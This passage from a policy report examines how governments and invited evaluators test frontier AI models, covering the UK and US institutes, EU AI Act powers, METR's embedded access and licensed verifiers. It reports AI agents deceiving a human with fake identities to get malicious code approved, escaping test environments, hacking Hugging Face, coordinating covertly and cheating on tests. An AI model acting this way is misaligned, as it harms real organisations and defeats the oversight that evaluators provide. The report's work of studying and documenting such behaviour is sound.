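| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, through the European Commission |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | No | No, though other US officials have restricted models |
| NSA, if the bill passes | Yes | Yes, unless it misses its deadline |

### The British institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the science ministry, with no law of its own. Its forerunner, a government task force, started with £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, a small number compared with the roughly 2,800 people who still work for the American nuclear regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI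 Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top specialists into government even though it pays less than private companies.

Developers give the institute unreleased models under voluntary agreements. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions in public versions and set the models hard tasks, such as finding flaws in software. They pass the results to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release.

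The institute also publishes research, some of which it can do without any company's permission. It compared the hacking skills of leading models and found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download the two Chinese models, so their makers could not have prevented the test. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

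### A test that reached real people

In early August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had misbehaved during its routine cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. The agents in these tests ran on non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Indian Express reports that in the worst case, an agent had written malicious code and needed a human's approval to run it on a live website. It created fake online identities and posed as a person to get that approval. Eastern Eye, which attributes the behaviour to Mythos, adds that the agent researched its targets and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The attempts failed, and researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

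The institute had never seen a model act so independently and deceptively without explicit prompting. But its researchers often remove a model's usual restrictions, so the incident is better evidence of what these models can do than of what ordinary customers will encounter.

The incident also showed that the institute had not sealed its test off from the outside world. It acknowledged that some agents had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations. Private testers have made the same mistake. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations, it found three cases in which models had escaped from a third party's test environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. Testing a hacking agent can cause the harm the test is meant to measure, whereas testing a hip implant in a laboratory puts no patient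 at risk.

### When a company withholds a model

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the British institute test it first, and the institute had no power to object. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that American testers had received access, and that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had been given the model. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

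Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, Politico reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him advising countries that rely on foreign technology to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

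Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law would pressure the companies, but it might not help if the American government told them to refuse. The institute, however, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements and would rather help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards.

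Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that does not depend on early access. For example, it could help set the requirements that British testing firms would have to meet to be certified by the national accreditation service. This would give a public body with technical skill a role in supervising private checkers, but the institute would need a wider mandate, and the work would compete for the same staff.

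### What the EU can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Companies with the most advanced models must also test them for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, with a transition period for older models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them in several ways:

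1. Under Article 91, it can require a company to supply documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it suspects a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to reduce a risk or correct a breach. In serious cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
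4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that a company also risks a fine if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing the kind of access that Anthropic could deny the British institute without penalty.

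### What the EU has used

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions, sending its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. Some concerned security, the use of independent evaluators and how models are monitored after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

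In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

There is no sign that the Commission has used its stronger powers. Uuk describes an open letter, also from November, urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that it had not yet taken these steps. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

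The Commission is not yet fully equipped to test models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should judge these evaluators' qualifications and when a company may delay or censor their findings. Hungary has proposed placing the EU's own safety teams inside AI companies.

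Legal power may not be enough, as the Commission's experience in the spring of 2026 shows. Before it could enforce these rules, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the first Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered access to another model, but the Commission had not decided which of its bodies would receive it. The British institute, which had no legal power, had already tested Mythos. Technical staff and a working relationship with the developer had mattered more than the prospect of enforcement.

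Even with full access, the AI Office would have the same problem as auditors of online platforms, because developers partly define the standards they have to meet. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let regulators compare companies without dictating what they choose.

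### The American centre

The Biden administration launched the American testing centre as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", so the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

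CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress has never formally authorised it, so a president can reshape it more easily than an agency with its own law. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. A House draft bill in June 2026 proposed authorising $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

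CAISSI obtains unreleased models through voluntary agreements, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies it works with. Its evaluations are unclassified and focus on hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It publishes guidance on testing models, as well as assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026.

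NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also tasks the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima, when it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The conflict matters less for now because CAISSI does not license anything, but it would become serious if Congress let the centre decide which models companies could release.

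### A voluntary order and a delayed launch

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system of government review. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The result determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

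A developer that declines therefore breaks no rule in the order. But the government has other ways to stop a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next launch, GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans for the model and what the model could do. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly, so the review had delayed general release by at least 12 days.

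The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the president, but OpenAI's announcement confirms that the government asked it to limit the launch. It is less clear that the export controls were punishment for refusing to cooperate with testing. Financial Express describes them as temporary and links them to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It is therefore uncertain what would happen to a company that refused a test, and this uncertainty may make companies more willing to agree.

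The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet, or whether officials would hold another company's model to the same one.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make review compulsory for the models it covers. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and explain its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological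 or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without waiting.

This last rule protects companies from long delays like those at England's new building regulator. But it would also make the NSA's protection weakest when the agency had the most work. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If all four had needed a review, the NSA would have had to examine them at the same time for part of August, even without extensions. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly. The FDA avoids this problem by not counting the time a device maker takes to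 reply, and the Commerce Department could write a similar rule if the bill allowed it.

The bill also focuses on release, while some of the danger now comes earlier. The agents in the British tests ran on models that the public could not yet use. The British institute warned in October that risks are emerging during development, when a company may already be using a model internally. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

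Two House committees have received the bill, but neither the House nor the Senate has passed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### The case for public testing

Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter most when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the tester has to know which details in its answers are hard to find and which are wrong, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A private evaluator without clearance also cannot use the NSA's classified test of hacking ability. The argument is much weaker for other checks. For example, checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework mainly requires access to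 its records and staff.

Public testers also aren't paid by the companies they test, so they avoid the conflict of interest that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to invent readings. The British institute does, however, depend on developers for access to their next models. It has published unwelcome findings anyway, but a tester with a legal right to access would not have to worry about losing it by doing so.

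The other main argument is legal force. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer accepts that responsible companies cooperate with the government but argues that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, favours compulsory vetting and considers direct government regulation the more straightforward approach, because everyone already understands the roles. It also describes government-licensed private verifiers, which the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow, as promising.

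### The case against

A long-standing objection to public inspection is that AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government can. Britain has recruited well despite this, so a government can build a good team on lower pay, though keeping one may be harder. CAISSI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, though the Commerce Department gave no reason.

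Opponents also worry about political control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. A White House official said the plan would fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the president has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", so under the plan, officials who found evidence of a model escaping human control would have to report it to people with a political reason to doubt it.

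The Center for American Progress is most concerned about concentrated power. It gives hypothetical examples of a president who controls the release of models and delays one company's model while clearing a rival's, or gives one political party early access before an election. It still accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to write the rules, limit restrictions to a set period, require officials to disclose them and let companies challenge them in court.

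Those safeguards would be especially important for tests that rely on secret information. If a classified test kept a model off the market, the public could not tell whether the model was dangerous or its maker had fallen out with the president. Judges and members of Congress could check only if the law gave them the right to see the classified results.

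## Evaluators invited in by AI companies

AI companies also let private outsiders examine their models, mostly without a law requiring it. Until 2026 these evaluators mainly ran short tests on new models before release. By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let some of them work inside the company and study confidential records. The companies still choose the evaluators and set the terms, and either could withdraw access.

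The evaluator with the deepest access is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It had a few dozen employees in 2025. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

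### From short tests to internal records

In a typical pre-release test, the evaluator gets a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks, gives it tasks and reports what it can do. The evaluator learns little about how the company trained the model or how the company's staff use it.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to confidential information about how the companies used them, for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. That conclusion depends on what the agents can access inside the company and who is monitoring them, so a test of one finished model could not have supported it.

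Companies have also begun to set conditions for their testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after models escaped from test environments run by third parties, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices. The request is reasonable, but it means Anthropic supervises the organisations that check it.

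### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

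OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and later extended this to six. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on their tests. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted in the report.

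OpenAI did restrict what the evaluators investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues give their scope as 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period is less than a third of the two months during which the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth.

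The investigators also had far more records than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them calling manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

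The main problem they saw was gullibility rather than deception. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI tools were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed them. The tools' summaries could also be wrong, overconfident or missing key details. EY made a similar mistake at Wirecard when it relied on documents from the company it was auditing. A tool built on another developer's model would be less likely to share the rogue agents' faults, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

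METR has since said that outsiders conducting a thorough investigation should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a deeper inquiry, they could remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. Most of this work would take far longer than six days.

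### The White House Accord

The breach increased pressure on the whole industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to give outside evaluators more access too.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company committed to four layers of control:

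1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

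Under the third layer, as in any compliance review, an evaluator could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed even if the design is too weak to catch a dangerous model. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text of the four layers, under which the evaluator reports its findings to the board committee. The text does not mention publication.

The Accord also leaves each company to find its own evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that Congress might later turn the commitments into law.

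### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

During difficult negotiations over the new arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

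On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe them:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
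- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

The seven questions from the first section bring out the differences between the two companies' terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; no end date reported | Apollo: six people for four months |
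| Who writes the standard? | No outside standard | No outside standard; each assessor has agreed topics |
| Who chooses the checker? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which often approves each team member too |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors; less clear for the other three |
| Who collects the evidence? | METR, using Anthropic's internal tools | The assessors, within the access OpenAI agrees to |
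| Whom can the checker interview? | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI selects or approves |
| Who judges the evidence? | METR | Each assessor |
| Who sees the findings? | The public, after limited redactions | The public, after redactions; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Who checks the checker? | No public body | No public body |

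Anthropic keeps three kinds of information from METR: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (basic design) of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but aims to share these details when they matter enough. Architecture can matter for safety, for instance if a new design makes a model's reasoning harder for people to read. To limit leaks further, the six evaluators are not allowed to share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

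METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who get less access than METR but can still publish without approval.

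Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also prevents OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can publish what someone says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system records. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo cannot establish it independently, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

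Apollo's assignment is to test four specific claims, for example that training did not reward models for working against their developers. This is one strength of the assignment, because evidence can disprove such claims. Auditors of online platforms rarely had claims this specific to check when they examined "systemic risks".

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will struggle even to keep up with its internal documents. A typical American nuclear plant has only two resident inspectors, but they have established procedures, support from visiting specialists and a plant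 that changes slowly. The law also requires their presence, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Altman had committed in September to giving evaluators access like an employee's. Mother Jones reports that many AI researchers thought the November terms fell short. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. It can also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk a security breach or expose intellectual property. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

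OpenAI describes the access as "deep". Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and may talk to the researchers responsible. The company calls these agreements a first phase and links them to its commitments under the White House Accord.

The arrangement probably satisfies the Accord, which requires only an outside assessment of a company's controls. It does not yet satisfy Altman's pledge, because METR must stay within one selected training run and Apollo can interview only the people OpenAI selects, whereas an employee studying the same questions could look beyond that run and ask any colleague for help. Mowshowitz, an AI writer, reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

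### METR's report on the pace of progress

The most important result of deep access so far came from an earlier project at Anthropic, separate from the six embedded evaluators' work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training methods, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR agreed in advance to the scope of the interviews, which excluded some especially sensitive topics.

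METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. One year of recent progress was therefore worth about

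12 × 1.9 ≈ 23 months

of progress at the earlier rate, or between 18 and 34 months if the interval is right. Staff who used the best internal model also estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR warned that such reports are hard to interpret, and a twelvefold gain for individuals is clearly not producing progress twelve times as fast.

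The access changed METR's views. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also revised its view of possible bottlenecks several times as more detailed data arrived, so a shorter visit might have led it to a different conclusion.

After reading the published and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also said that the published one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had already found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were not detailed enough.

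These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than the finding about speed. Anthropic was about to go public, and investors may well have seen rapid progress as good news.

### What a reader can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this project, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

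Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic's commercial interest favors the same decision, so an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more for a particular passage.

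Readers can follow METR's reasoning about the published index scores and compare its estimate with Anthropic's. But some of the most informative scores belong to models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge it, although it bears directly on whether progress will speed up further. METR concedes, in a text reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

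Company auditors also keep their working papers private, but PCAOB inspectors can read them. No American agency routinely checks METR's evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. Elected officials could then examine the evidence and, if they kept it secret, Anthropic's competitors would not see it.

### Dependence without fees

METR has no fees to lose, but it still depends on companies for access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, as saying that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

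Some evaluators charge the companies they examine. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the way banks shopped for credit ratings before 2008. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would not help METR, which needs access more than money. A legal right to enter AI companies would help it more. A California expert panel was due to advise in November on whether to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

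In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators proposed another partial remedy. They asked companies to admit several groups of evaluators, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and let each fully control what it writes. This would make it harder for a company to hide a problem by excluding one critic. But the company could still exclude all of them, and each additional group makes leaks more likely.

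METR's record at Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can still criticize a company it depends on for access. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May. However, this is limited evidence because it comes from one company, and nobody outside METR can know which criticisms it softened or left out.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to evaluators can also face pressure. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

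Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

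OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company says an internal investigation confirmed that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It also says their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who had urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

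Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR in November. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator, especially if they do not know what the company permits. Congress addressed a similar problem in aviation in 2020, when it forbade manufacturers to stop their FAA representatives from talking to the agency. In October METR proposed that AI developers let evaluators interview staff in private. This would protect employees only if the company could not tell from the published report who had said what.

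## Private AI verifiers licensed by the state

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it to. Several American politicians want governments to license outside evaluators, and some proposals would also require developers to submit to evaluation. A licensed evaluator of this kind is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). California passed a law in 2026 that will have the state approve IVOs, but no company has to hire one. Illinois passed a law that requires audits but does not license auditors. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

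### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that the two usual ways of regulating AI both fail. Legislatures and agencies are too slow to turn their goals into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but nobody elected them to decide, for example, how much risk the public should accept in return for faster innovation.

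Hadfield and Clark would split the work in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators work out how to achieve it, and get a licence by showing that their methods do.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
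4. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

A private regulator of banks, for instance, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. It could also write rules for its clients and penalise those that break them. The IVOs in current American laws and bills have a narrower job, mainly assessing and reporting. Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets would suit every situation. Clark works for one of the companies that a licensed verifier would check.

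The main attraction of private verifiers is that they can replace a test as soon as it no longer suits newer models, whereas a test prescribed by law would soon be out of date. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods because the government could revoke their licences if their work proved inadequate.

Private verifiers could also offer better pay than public agencies. An agency usually needs a legislature's approval to raise salaries, while a verifier can set its fees high enough to compete with AI companies for specialists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. Fees would also help pay for equipment. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the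 Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. That is 4 per cent of the $10 million Congress set aside in 2024 for the American testing centre. A verifier with fee income could buy its own computing instead of accepting it free from the company it was investigating.

The scheme depends on the government being able to tell good verifiers from bad ones. That is feasible for fraudulent transactions, which happen every day, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose that a verifier has five clients, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of a clean record after ten years is

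0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent.

If a careless verifier let the yearly risk rise to 3 per cent, it would still have a clean record with a chance of

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show that a government could wait ten years and still not know which verifier to trust. It would have to judge verifiers on their methods and on smaller incidents, and it would need its own technical staff to do that.

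### California approves auditors but requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up the IVO designation, while AB 1405 covers everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law.

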